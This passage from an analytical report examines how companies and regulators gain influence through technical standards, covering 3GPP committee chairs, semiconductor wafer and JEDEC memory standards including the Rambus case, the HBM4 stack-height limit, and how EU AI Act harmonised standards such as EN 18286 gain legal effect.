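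An approved document may also contain other people's ideas. Qualcomm (2022) points out that the engineer named on it may only have been the editor who wrote down what a long discussion had settled. Some contributions contain a key part of the system's design, while others matter far less. A standards chairman at Nokia makes a similar complaint and adds that flooding meetings with documents slows the work. Both companies compete with Huawei and have an interest in playing down its totals, but their objection would apply equally to their own totals.

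### Do chairs change the outcome?

Committee chairs have more obvious power because they run the meetings, decide whether to accept technical contributions and judge whether members have reached consensus. Companies therefore compete to have their employees appointed as chairs, and disputes involving a few chairs have gone to court.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held a standards body liable after officials of its boiler safety committee used their positions against a competitor of one official's employer. They had arranged an official letter suggesting that the competitor's product was unsafe. In mobile telephony, TruePosition, which made phone-location technology, accused Ericsson and other companies of using their chair positions at 3GPP to keep its technology out of 4G. The governing bodies of 3GPP and ETSI did not find that the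 chair had broken their procedures.

The *Hydrolevel* case shows that an official can misuse a post, but not how often this happens. The largest study of chairs, Baron and Kanevskaia's *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (2021), examines how people get the job. The pair collected 310,685 attendance records from 3GPP and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocols. Participants represent their employers at 3GPP but take part as individuals at the IETF.

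From 2014 to 2017, employees of the 20 most active companies made up 52% of attendees at 3GPP but held 82% of the chair positions. Chairs also had much more experience than attendees in general. They had attended an average of 113 meetings, compared with 57, and had about three and a half times as many recent patented inventions. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that large companies can buy leadership posts.

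Baron and Kanevskaia then compared each new chair with the other people who had attended the group in the previous year. Once they accounted for experience and patents, working for a top company no longer made a statistically significant difference at 3GPP, but employees of the top five companies kept an advantage at the IETF.

Attendance records do not capture some differences between people, such as talent for running a meeting. The researchers therefore also followed individuals who changed employers, to see whether the same person became more likely to get a chair after joining a leading company. But a company might hire someone because it expects that person to become chair, so they looked separately at people whose employer changed through a merger, acquisition or spin-off, which is unlikely to depend on one engineer's chances of becoming chair. They again found that working for a leading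 company brought no consistent benefit at 3GPP and some benefit at the IETF, though the IETF evidence from mergers was weak.

This is surprising, because the IETF is the body that asks participants to set their employers' interests aside. One possible reason is that 3GPP, unlike the IETF, has a rule to balance its leadership. A chair and vice-chair cannot normally come from the same region or corporate group.

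Money may still matter, because companies pay for the travel and working hours that turn an employee into an experienced candidate, and the study cannot separate the effect of that spending from the effect of personal ability. Its main comparison for 3GPP covers only 110 appointments, so it could also have missed a modest effect. Above all, the study explains who becomes chair but does not test whether the choice of chair changes the standards. A direct test would have to compare what happened to similar proposals before and after an unexpected change of chair. Qualcomm and Intel were among the funders of the research centre where Baron worked.

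Later figures on China have the same limitation. SESEC reports that China's share of chair and vice-chair posts at 3GPP rose from 19% in 2017 to 36% in 2021. By contrast, *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* reports that Chinese individuals' share of chairs was well below their share of attendees. The two figures may measure different things, because a European can represent a Chinese company. For example, Georg Mayer chaired 3GPP's group on services and system design from 2019 to 2023, and 3GPP lists him as Huawei's representative in that period, registered through ETSI. An employee of the American company Intel succeeded him.

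China holds between 5 and 17 times as many leadership posts at ISO and IEC as it did about two decades ago, depending on the type of post. The United States Studies Centre found that this growth mostly matched the growth of China's economy and its output of inventions, and saw no sign yet that China had captured either body. European countries held more posts than their output of inventions would predict. In *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023), the think tank ITIF acknowledges that chairs can shape the agenda and the order of speakers, but argues that holding such posts is not the same as having power.

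### Royalties without control over public rules

The clearest gains from mobile standards were commercial. Essential patents earned some companies royalties and gave others better access to the market. Companies that participated heavily in setting the standards also influenced the technology itself, as the choice of 5G codes shows, but they had to bargain with rivals who could also influence it.

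The firms that shaped telecommunications standards had much less control over public rules. Governments decided who could use which radio frequencies and which companies could run networks. 3GPP's specifications have no legal standing of their own. They become formal standards only when one of its partner bodies adopts them, and even then they mainly describe how equipment should connect. They do not determine whether a government trusts a supplier.

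Huawei sent more people to 3GPP meetings than any other company and had a large share of the approved contributions, but the United States and several other countries still restricted its equipment on security grounds. US export controls also raised doubts about whether Huawei's engineers could attend some standards meetings, because other participants might not be allowed to share technical information with them.

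## What influence did semiconductor standards give, and to whom?

Semiconductor companies use standards to set the size of the silicon wafers on which factories make chips, and to specify how finished chips exchange signals. For more than 20 years the industry also published roadmaps, which were shared forecasts of the technology future chips would need. As in mobile telephony, some of the companies that gained most had not written the standards.

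### Wafers and the firms that sell the machines

In the early 1970s chipmakers ordered silicon wafers in more than 2,000 specifications. Silicon was scarce, yet suppliers had to keep large stocks of wafers that were nearly identical but not interchangeable. In 1973 SEMI, the trade association for suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials, published common specifications. By the mid-1970s over 80% of the wafers shipped met them, according to SEMI (2018).

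The wafer suppliers had started this work themselves. They limited the choice of diameters, thicknesses and a few other dimensions, but left electrical properties to each customer. Bullis (1993), in *Evolution of Silicon Material Characterization*, a history written for NIST, considers this division key to the standard's success. Chipmakers could agree on these dimensions without revealing how they made their chips. A committee that tried to standardise tests for phosphors, the materials that glow in screens, made no progress because companies feared that even discussing their raw materials would give away secrets.

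Equipment makers probably gained the most. Before the 1970s, each large chipmaker designed and built its own machinery. Once wafers came in a few known sizes, an independent company could design one machine and sell it to many customers. By the early 1990s, these suppliers were doing much of the industry's process development.

SEMI's standards have influence mainly through contracts. An order for a piece of chipmaking equipment typically cites about 25 of them, according to I-Connect007's *1,000th SEMI Industry Standard Marks 40+ Years of Microelectronics Innovation*.

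A country can also write a standard that benefits another country. In 1968 a US Air Force group introduced MIL-STD-883, a demanding set of tests for military chips. Many American suppliers thought it excessive and obtained waivers. Japanese chipmakers applied its principles strictly, and Bullis describes it as a "formidable weapon" in their efforts to improve quality and efficiency.

Bullis also warns that a committee that acts too early may choose the wrong values, while one that waits too long finds many rival methods already in use. Between 1964 and the early 1980s, standards bodies adopted four different conversion factors for measuring oxygen in silicon. The same wafer could appear to contain nearly twice as much oxygen under one standard as under another. A joint experiment by American, European, Japanese and Chinese organisations eventually settled the figure.

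### Who paid for 300 mm wafers?

A wafer 300 mm across has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm wafer, so it holds more than twice as many chips. But the industry needed new machines for almost every step to use the larger wafers. Early estimates of the total cost ranged from $15 billion to $50 billion, and equipment makers would have to spend much of their share before chipmakers ordered anything.

SEMI's members could not cover that cost alone. At a meeting in Geneva in April 1994, SEMI began pressing chipmakers to commit to a single wafer size. The chipmakers agreed there only to choose a common size, and they chose 300 mm that December, according to Semiconductor Digest. This removed the risk that a supplier would build machines for the wrong size, but did not settle who would pay for them.

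Thirteen chipmakers from Asia, Europe and North America formed a consortium in 1995 to test the new 300 mm machines. Chipmakers in Japan and Korea worked through another consortium, Selete. Chip History's *300mm Semiconductor Wafers and the revolution that almost wasn't* includes correspondence from the time in which one writer says that Selete spent more than $10 million per machine, much more than the international group, and expected equipment makers to bear less of the burden. An analysis in Chip History's *300mm Semiconductor Wafers get a reprieve* urged chipmakers to buy "bridge tools", which could process 200 mm wafers at first and 300 mm wafers after an upgrade. Suppliers could then earn money from their new designs before any 300 mm factory was ready.

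The common 300 mm wafer size was open to every chipmaker, but few could afford to use it. An executive at the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC told Semiconductor Digest that an efficient 300 mm factory would cost around $3 billion, and that a full 200 mm factory would make chips at a lower cost than a partly empty 300 mm one. For example, suppose a full 300 mm factory makes each chip for a third less than a full 200 mm factory. If nearly all its costs are fixed and orders fill only half of it, each chip costs about a third more than in the full 200 mm factory.

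Fewer than half as many chipmakers used 300 mm wafers as used 200 mm wafers, according to I-Connect007's *Number of IC Manufacturers Using 300mm Wafers Less than Half Using 200mm*. The largest users were memory makers, big contract manufacturers such as TSMC, and Intel. The price of a factory explains this concentration much better than the wafer specification does.

The next wafer size, 450 mm, shows that standards can do little when the economics are poor. Intel, Samsung and TSMC announced in *Intel, Samsung Electronics, TSMC reach agreement for 450 mm wafer manufacturing transition* that they would work together on the larger wafers. SEMI later published 19 standards for them and had 14 more in preparation, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Update on 450mm SEMI Standards*. But the transition stalled, as the machines were expensive and larger wafers saved little in lithography, the step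 that prints the circuit patterns. Chipmakers still invest in the older 300 mm size, and Digitimes (2026) reports a SEMI projection of $149 billion in spending on factory equipment for it in 2026.

### JEDEC and the memory chip

A computer maker can buy memory from Samsung, SK hynix or Micron and expect it to work with the same processor, because JEDEC, a US-based industry association, publishes the electrical and timing rules for DRAM, the main type of computer memory.

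JEDEC membership is open to companies that make electronics or provide related products and services. Each company has one vote per ballot, however many subsidiaries it has, according to JEDEC's *Membership Dues & Details*. Chip buyers such as Nvidia take part, but JEDEC acknowledges in its legal guidelines that its standards reflect "principally" the viewpoint of chip manufacturers.

Chips that followed JEDEC standards made up more than 96% of DRAM sales between 2004 and 2008, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 9.12.2009* (2009), which concerned the company Rambus.

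### The Rambus case

Rambus designs memory technology and licenses it to manufacturers. In April 1990 its founders applied for a US patent on a faster form of DRAM. An applicant can later split an application and add new claims, which keep the original filing date if the original description supports them. Rambus split its application into 11 and amended several of them over the following years. This meant that when it saw what other companies were planning, it could try to write claims that covered their plans.

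Rambus first attended JEDEC's memory committee as a guest in December 1991 and joined JEDEC two months later. The committee was then drafting the SDRAM standard, which JEDEC approved in 1993. Rambus's patent claims later covered two of the standard's features, the settings for how long a chip waits before delivering data and how much data it delivers at a time.

In October 1995 the committee surveyed its members about features for a successor, DDR. Two of these features also became the subject of Rambus patents. One was sending data on both the rise and the fall of the clock signal, and the other was a circuit that keeps the chip in step with that signal. Rambus attended its last meeting in December and resigned in June 1996, saying that its licensing terms might not be consistent with JEDEC's. The DDR standard, which JEDEC's board approved in 1999, included all four features.

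That year Rambus began telling manufacturers that chips made to either standard infringed its patents. Some bought licences and others went to court. By then switching to another design would have been expensive, because makers of memory, processors and computers would all have had to agree on it and test new products. If, for example, avoiding a patented feature adds 1% to the cost of a chip while the committee is still drafting, but 10% once factories are producing the chip, the patent's owner can charge up to about 1% during drafting and about 10% once production has begun.

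The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, which enforces US competition law, filed a complaint against Rambus in 2002. An administrative judge dismissed it in 2004, but the commissioners overturned his decision in July 2006. They found that Rambus had deceived JEDEC about its patents and unlawfully gained a monopoly in the four technologies. In February 2007 they limited the royalties it could collect.

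A federal appeals court set aside the FTC's orders in April 2008. The court's opinion, published online by the UN's intellectual property agency WIPO, depends on what JEDEC would have done if it had known about the patents. The FTC had concluded that JEDEC would have either left Rambus's technology out of the standards or demanded a promise of reasonable royalties, but the FTC could not say which was more likely.

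The court was willing to assume that keeping rival technologies out of the standard through deception would harm competition. But if JEDEC would have chosen Rambus's technology anyway, the deception only allowed Rambus to charge more, and a lawful monopolist does not break US monopolisation rules just by using deceit to raise its prices. The FTC had not ruled out that JEDEC would have made the same choice without the deception, so it had not proved its case.

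The judges also had "serious concerns" about the evidence that Rambus had broken JEDEC's rules. Both sides agreed that Rambus held no patent essential to a JEDEC standard when it attended its last meeting. JEDEC's written policy covered patents and pending applications, but the FTC's case appeared to depend on a duty to reveal planned amendments too. Some former committee members testified that they had understood the policy to include this duty, but another disagreed. An earlier court had criticized the policy's "staggering lack of defining details". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the FTC dismissed its complaint in May 2009.

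The European Commission's case had a different legal basis. The Commission was mainly concerned that Rambus might be abusing a dominant position by charging royalties it could not have obtained without the alleged deception. The Commission did not have to show that Rambus had excluded a rival, and it said it did not need to show a breach of JEDEC's exact rules either. It also took the preliminary view that JEDEC's members would probably have designed a standard free of Rambus's patents. The FTC had found insufficient evidence for that conclusion.

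Rambus disagreed with these preliminary findings but offered to limit its royalties worldwide for five years. The European Commission made the offer binding in December 2009 and closed the case without deciding whether Rambus had broken the law.

| Maximum royalty, as a share of the selling price | FTC order of 2007 (set aside in 2008) | European commitments of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| SDRAM chips | 0.25% for three years, then nothing | Nothing |
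| DDR chips | 0.5% for three years, then nothing | Nothing |
| DDR2 and DDR3 chips | No limit | 1.5% |

Rambus had been charging a 3.5% royalty on DDR in existing contracts. On DDR sales of $1 billion, that would be $35 million, compared with $5 million under the FTC's order and nothing under the European commitments. The commitments did not cover past royalties, however, and memory makers thought the 1.5% rate for newer chips was too high.

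### What the case changed about disclosure

The dispute exposed two weaknesses in relying on members to disclose their patents. A rule has to specify whether it covers future patent claims and when in the drafting process the duty to disclose begins. Even with a clear rule, someone who sues over a breach may have to prove what a committee would have chosen many years earlier if the member had disclosed the patent.

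JEDEC revised its rules in June 2010. Its *Patent Policy* requires members to disclose any potentially essential patent claims they know of, though they need not search for them. A company that joins a committee also agrees to license its essential patents on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It can refuse only by giving notice and leaving the committee within 120 days, and it cannot refuse for technology that it proposed itself. The promise also binds anyone who later buys the patents.

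Because the licensing promise comes with membership, a member can no longer escape its terms by hiding a patent. As in mobile telephony, the promise does not bind outsiders or define a reasonable royalty, and companies can still dispute which patents are essential. In a later dispute between the memory companies Netlist and SK hynix, a US trade judge found JEDEC's policy unenforceable. The International Trade Commission reversed that finding but, as the Essential Patent Blog reports, did not resolve the licensing questions because it decided that SK hynix had not infringed the patents.

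Rambus's royalties are poor evidence that it controlled JEDEC. Rambus had one vote, it left before the committee finished DDR, and its rival memory design never displaced JEDEC's. Its leverage came from patents on features that other companies had already built into their products.

### One number in the HBM4 standard

A single measurement in a newer JEDEC standard, HBM4, can affect which manufacturing method companies use. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM chips placed beside an AI processor. HBM4, the fourth main generation, has 2,048 data connections that each carry up to 8 gigabits per second, or about 2 terabytes per second in total, according to StorageNewsletter's *JEDEC and Industry Leaders Collaborate to Release JESD270-4 HBM4 Standard* (2025).

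The standard also limits the height of the stack to 775 microns, up from 720 microns in the previous generation. TechPowerUp's *JEDEC Agrees to Relax HBM4 Package Thickness* (2024) reported that companies had settled on the higher limit by March 2024. JEDEC published the standard in April 2025.

Memory makers currently join the layers with tiny bumps of solder, which take up space. A newer method, hybrid bonding, presses copper pads directly together with almost no gap. This makes the stack shorter, but the surfaces have to be extremely flat and clean. Processor makers already use it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026). Joining 16 or 20 layers this way is much harder than joining one.

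Dividing the height limit by the number of memory layers gives a rough idea of the pressure on manufacturers. This calculation leaves out the base chip and other parts of the stack.

| Stack | Height limit (microns) | Height per layer (microns) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, 12 layers | 720 | 60 |
| HBM4 with 16 layers, had the old limit stayed | 720 | 45 |
| HBM4 with 16 layers | 775 | 48 |
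| Future stack with 20 layers, current limit | 775 | 39 |
| Future stack with 20 layers, proposed limit | 900 | 45 |

The extra 55 microns gave each of the 16 layers about 3.4 microns more, which was enough for manufacturers to keep using solder bumps. This suited SK hynix, which had treated hybrid bonding as a backup. SK hynix holds about 70% of Nvidia's orders for the current generation of this memory and will build all of it with solder, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding to HBM5* (2026). A tighter limit might have benefited Samsung, which had invested more heavily in hybrid bonding, and the companies that sell bonding machines.

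None of this shows that SK hynix engineered the change. Samsung also avoided the risk of moving a difficult process into mass production. The number also had a physical reason, which goes back to the wafer standards. Processors come from 300 mm wafers that are 775 microns thick, and a cooling plate has to touch both the processor and the memory beside it, so a taller stack would stick out.

Companies are now discussing a limit of between 825 and 900 microns for stacks of 20 layers. Industry sources told ZDNet Korea in March 2026 that memory makers favour a higher limit because hybrid bonding would require expensive new equipment. TSMC also has a reason to want a higher limit, because its next packaging process will stack processor chips on top of one another, making the processors thicker than 775 microns. TSMC has a near-monopoly on the packaging process that joins this memory to AI processors,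 and that position may influence the new limit more than its single vote at JEDEC does.

JEDEC has also published a standard that could reduce this dependence. *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* (Shilov, 2026) describes a version of HBM4 with 512 data connections instead of 2,048. Each connection has to carry four times as much data to match HBM4's speed, but with fewer connections, manufacturers can replace the silicon layer under the chips with a cheaper organic material. They then don't need the kind of packaging that TSMC dominates.

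For Chinese buyers, government policy matters more than either design. The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, and a company cannot avoid those restrictions by designing its processors to the JEDEC standard.

### Roadmaps and why the industry stopped paying for them

A chipmaker planning to print smaller circuits needs new lithography machines, new chemicals and new measuring instruments at about the same time. A supplier that is ready two years before the others earns nothing from its work until they catch up. The industry's roadmaps helped suppliers coordinate their timing by listing what each technology would have to achieve, and by when.

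The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, started a national roadmap in 1992. Hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government worked on it, according to *International Technology Roadmaps*. Organisations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1997, and the project became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* explains that the roadmap looked up to 15 years ahead, with a full revision every other year until 2013.

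The roadmap was voluntary, but suppliers aimed for its dates because they expected their customers and the makers of complementary products to do the same, much as firms adopt a compatibility standard. The people who wrote the requirements could also draw attention and research money to particular problems, because the roadmap's tables marked in red any target that no known manufacturing method could meet.

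Public money supported some of this coordination. American chipmakers founded SEMATECH, a research consortium, in 1987 to improve their manufacturing, and the US Defense Department paid about half of its early budget. SEMATECH worked with suppliers on equipment and individual production steps, and helped organise the roadmap. Its funding gave companies a reason to cooperate that a published forecast alone would not have.

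It is hard to tell how much the roadmap sped up progress. Circuits had been shrinking steadily for decades before it existed. Bullis reports that the smallest features on a chip halved about every 6.4 years during the 1980s, in line with the earlier trend. The roadmap may have helped the industry keep up a pace that competition had already set.

The last edition of the roadmap appeared in July 2016. The Semiconductor Industry Association had told participants that it would no longer fund the work, according to Singer's *New roadmap, new strategy*. Semiconductor Digest's *The Last Technology Roadmap* notes that only a few companies were still developing the most advanced manufacturing processes by then. Market concentration had probably removed much of the need for a public roadmap, because a handful of large chipmakers can discuss their plans privately with suppliers and have good reason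 to hide them from one another. The IEEE launched a successor in 2016 that gives more attention to whole computing systems.

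## How does a European AI standard gain legal effect, and who can refuse it?

Like 3GPP's specifications, the standards that JTC 21 writes for the EU's AI Act have no legal standing when they leave the committee. But the European Commission can give the AI standards legal effect by publishing a reference to them in the EU's Official Journal, a step known as citation. Authorities must then presume that a company following a cited standard meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

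Since 1985, EU product legislation has set "essential requirements", and European standards bodies have written harmonised standards with the technical detail. The AI Act uses this method for high-risk AI systems. Some of these have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and biometric identification. Others form part of products, such as lifts and medical devices, that are already covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I.

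The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the relevant articles in July 2026 and gave companies more time to comply.

### From request to presumption

A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, in which the Commission tells the standards bodies which legal requirements to cover and by when. The bodies can decline. CEN and CENELEC accepted the first AI request in 2023 and gave the work to JTC 21. The European Commission has asked for standards on ten subjects:

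- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record-keeping through logs
- information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

European Commission officials follow the drafting closely. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered as counsellors in JTC 21. They attend meetings and explain the Act, but they do not vote or draft. CEN and CENELEC must also report to the Commission every six months.

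In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together. They reviewed the drafts early because, when the Commission relied on outside consultants to assess standards, it often discovered such problems only after a standards body had finished its text.

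Once CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and the request. Its checklist requires reproducible tests and clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Under the checklist, a standard's requirements should also concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of its maker. That criterion suits a standard on accuracy better than one on quality management, because the Act's rules on quality management apply to the company itself.

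If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision citing the standard. Article 40 of the Act then gives the presumption of conformity. According to Springlex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), an unofficial copy, the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". A cited standard on logging would therefore not help a company prove that its system is accurate.

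The presumption changes who bears the burden of proof. Suppose an authority suspects that a company's recruitment software keeps too few records to reconstruct a mistake. If the company followed a cited standard on logging, the authority has to show that the records still fall short of the Act, whereas a company that designed its own logs has to show that they comply. Following the standard therefore helps the company but doesn't guarantee that it will win.

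### EN 18286, the first AI Act standard

EN 18286 covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to design, document and monitor its AI systems. It was the first AI Act standard to complete the process. The dates of the Commission's requests come from the Council of the EU, and the later dates come from CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

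| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests AI standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| June 2025 | The Commission replaces its request with a new one |
| 30 October 2025 | The draft of EN 18286 opens for public comment |
| 11 June 2026 | The final vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's decision citing the standard takes effect |

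The standard took almost 41 months from the first request to citation. For the first 14 of those months, the Act had not been published, so the experts could not be sure what it would require. The Commission cited the standard only about three months after it was adopted, probably helped by its earlier work with the drafters.

A harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the law. In EN 18286, this is Annex ZA. The standard's presumption of conformity covers Article 17, on quality management, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026). This legal effect is much narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests when it claims that the standard "changes everything".

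EN 18286 also covers risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. However, it only requires a company to have procedures for them. A recruitment software company could follow every clause and still have to prove by other means that its training data meet Article 10 and that people can oversee the software as Article 14 requires.

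The Act's wording also leaves some doubt about whether the presumption covers Article 17. Article 40 gives the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The Omnibus added a paragraph that refers to a presumption for both sections but left the original sentence unchanged. The Commission and law firms treat the presumption as covering Article 17, but an opponent in court might argue otherwise.

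When the Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, it had not yet cited a standard on any of the other nine subjects. CEN-CENELEC describes the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as still to come. Companies can read and prepare for drafts that have gone to public enquiry, but following a draft gives no presumption of conformity, and its requirements may change.

The earliest standards may influence later ones. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards that would let companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws together. The European Parliament and Council want these new standards to build on those already cited. Machinery makers, whom the Omnibus moved to separate rules, may also rely on the AI Act's standards until the EU has AI standards for machinery. A definition that JTC 21 chooses now could therefore reappear in rules for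 products its experts never discussed.

### When a standard removes the need for an outside assessor

Harmonised standards also help determine who checks a biometric system before its maker sells it. This applies to systems under Annex III, point 1, which covers remote biometric identification, emotion recognition, and sorting people into categories by their biometric data.

Before a company can sell camera software that recognises people banned from a stadium, it must show that the software meets the requirements in Section 2, which include risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the rules on conformity assessment, describes two procedures. Under internal control, the company assesses its own software. Under the other, a notified body assesses the company's quality management system and technical documentation.

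| The company's situation | Who assesses the software |
|---|---|
| It has fully applied cited standards covering the Section 2 requirements | The company, or a notified body if the company prefers |
| There are no cited standards and no common specifications | A notified body |
| It has applied only part of a cited standard, or none of it | A notified body |
| The Commission cited a standard with a restriction | A notified body, for the restricted part |
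| There are no cited standards, but the company has applied the Commission's common specifications | The company, or a notified body if the company prefers |
| There are no cited standards, and the company has not applied the common specifications | A notified body |

If EN 18286 were the only standard cited when the rules began to apply, the stadium company would need a notified body. Following EN 18286 would help it prove that its quality management system met Article 17, but Article 17 is not one of the Section 2 requirements. The company could choose internal control only after the Commission had cited standards or issued common specifications for those requirements and the company had applied them.

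JTC 21 can therefore remove a compulsory outside check by finishing its work. The content of the standards then matters more, because the maker may be the only one to apply their tests before the system is in use. Authorities can still investigate afterwards. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, and the maker needs or chooses an outside assessment, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

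For the other uses in Annex III, following a standard does not change who assesses the system. A company that sells recruitment software, for example, assesses it under internal control whether or not it follows a standard. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses, but it must consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

The rule for products in Annex I is closer to the one for biometrics. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards for the product. A manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system can use this option only if it also follows harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Section 2 requirements. The Omnibus kept this condition but clarified that including high-risk AI in a product does not by itself make an outside assessment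 mandatory.

### How late standards postponed the law

The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027. By late 2025, CEN and CENELEC had missed the first request's deadline and the European Commission had cited no standards. The Commission said that problems including the lack of standards, missing guidance, and member states' delays in appointing authorities and assessment bodies could raise companies' costs and threaten the law's introduction.

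The Commission therefore proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in May 2026, the Belgian news site The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The final regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
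|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The delay in finishing the standards gave the standards bodies influence that does not depend on what they write. It helped persuade legislators to postpone duties that elected representatives had already approved. Late standards were only one cause of the postponement, and the chronology does not show that anyone slowed the drafting on purpose. The experts had to turn a new law into tests and procedures, and reach consensus on them, while the law was still changing.

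The delay could have a permanent effect on some systems. The Act's high-risk rules generally do not cover a system that is already on the market when they begin to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. Suppose a company first sells a recruitment program in March 2027. The program would have had to comply from its first sale under the original dates, but under the new ones the company can keep selling the same version after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

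The European Commission originally wanted to link the start date more closely to the standards. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have started the duties for Annex III systems six months after the Commission confirmed that enough standards and other support were available, and those for Annex I products 12 months after. In the proposal, the dates that later became law were only the latest possible start dates.

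For example, if the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that enough support was available, the duties for recruitment software would have begun on 1 July. Each month of delay in the standards committee could have postponed those duties by a month, up to the final deadline.

Parliament and the Council removed that link. The duties for Annex III systems now begin on 2 December 2027, regardless of when or whether JTC 21 finishes the standards. Companies also have more reason to want the standards on time. If the standards are late again, the stadium company will have to find a notified body, and the recruitment company will have to prove compliance without a presumption. Small companies would probably struggle most.

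Fixed dates limit the influence of delay but do not remove it, because legislators can amend the Act again, as they have already done days before a deadline. A second postponement would be harder to justify, though, because the Omnibus instructs the Commission to have support measures ready in time. These can include guidance and common specifications, which don't depend on JTC 21.

### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

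CEN can adopt an international standard as a European one, and the Commission says it prefers to use international standards where they fit the law. The Commission did not accept the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, though it might have seemed suitable because companies were already using it. If the Commission had accepted it, SC 42's members, including countries outside Europe, would in effect have written part of the EU's compliance procedure.

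The Commission instead found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concepts of risk and the aims of their management systems. It ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17.

ISO's management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty, often on an organisation's own objectives. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Suppose recruitment software wrongly rejects 200 qualified people a year, but few of them find out. A company focused mainly on its own objectives might consider this a small risk, because it expects few complaints and little damage to its reputation. Under the Act, the harm to the 200 applicants counts even if the company is never affected.

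Companies using ISO/IEC 42001 must also consider how their systems affect people, but they have more freedom than under Article 17 to set their own aims and decide which risks to accept. Article 17 requires a system for complying with the law, and a company cannot choose a lower level of protection because it suits its business.

After rejecting ISO/IEC 42001, the Commission asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can still use much of its earlier work, since both standards require organised procedures and records, but its certificate does not give it the Act's presumption of conformity. The rejection is good evidence that international standards bodies cannot count on Europe to adopt their definitions, even when they finish their standard first.

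### Refusing a standard, or replacing it

The Commission has more power to refuse a standard than to improve one. It can decline to cite a standard, or cite it with a restriction. But it says it cannot interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and fits the law. In practice, the line between law and technical content is hard to draw. For example, an official who explains what the Act means by discrimination may also change how the experts decide to measure it.

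If the standards fail, the Commission can write its own rules. The European Commission's *Article 41*, its online copy of the rules on common specifications, allows this only if the Commission has first asked the standards bodies for a standard. One of the following must then be true:

- No standards body accepted the request.
- The bodies missed the deadline.
- The standards do not adequately address concerns about fundamental rights.
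- The standards do not comply with the request.

Another condition is that the Commission has not already cited standards that cover the requirements and does not expect to cite any within a reasonable period. This protects a standards body that is late but still making progress. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline, for example, but as long as they can credibly promise a standard soon, the Commission has a weak case for replacing that standard.

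A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, adds to this protection. In the text reproduced by Springlex (2024), common specifications are an "exceptional fall back solution", and the Commission should take account of delays caused by a standard's technical complexity. Before adopting common specifications, the Commission must also consult an advisory forum and submit them to a committee of member states.

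Common specifications give companies a presumption of conformity, as cited standards do, but a company that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping specifications, so a standards body can regain control of a subject by producing an acceptable text. Common specifications cannot cover the quality management requirements in Article 17, because Article 41 does not extend to them.

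In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans for common specifications, though it would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. In the meantime it might issue guidance, which can explain how the Commission interprets the law but does not give a company the presumption of conformity that a cited standard would. The threat of common specifications may still encourage the standards bodies to finish their work and listen to the Commission's comments. So far the Commission has not used its power to adopt them for the Act's high-risk requirements.

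After the Commission has cited a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object if it believes the standard does not fully satisfy the law. This gives governments that lost a vote in the standards body another chance to oppose the standard, but the Commission, which had approved it, decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

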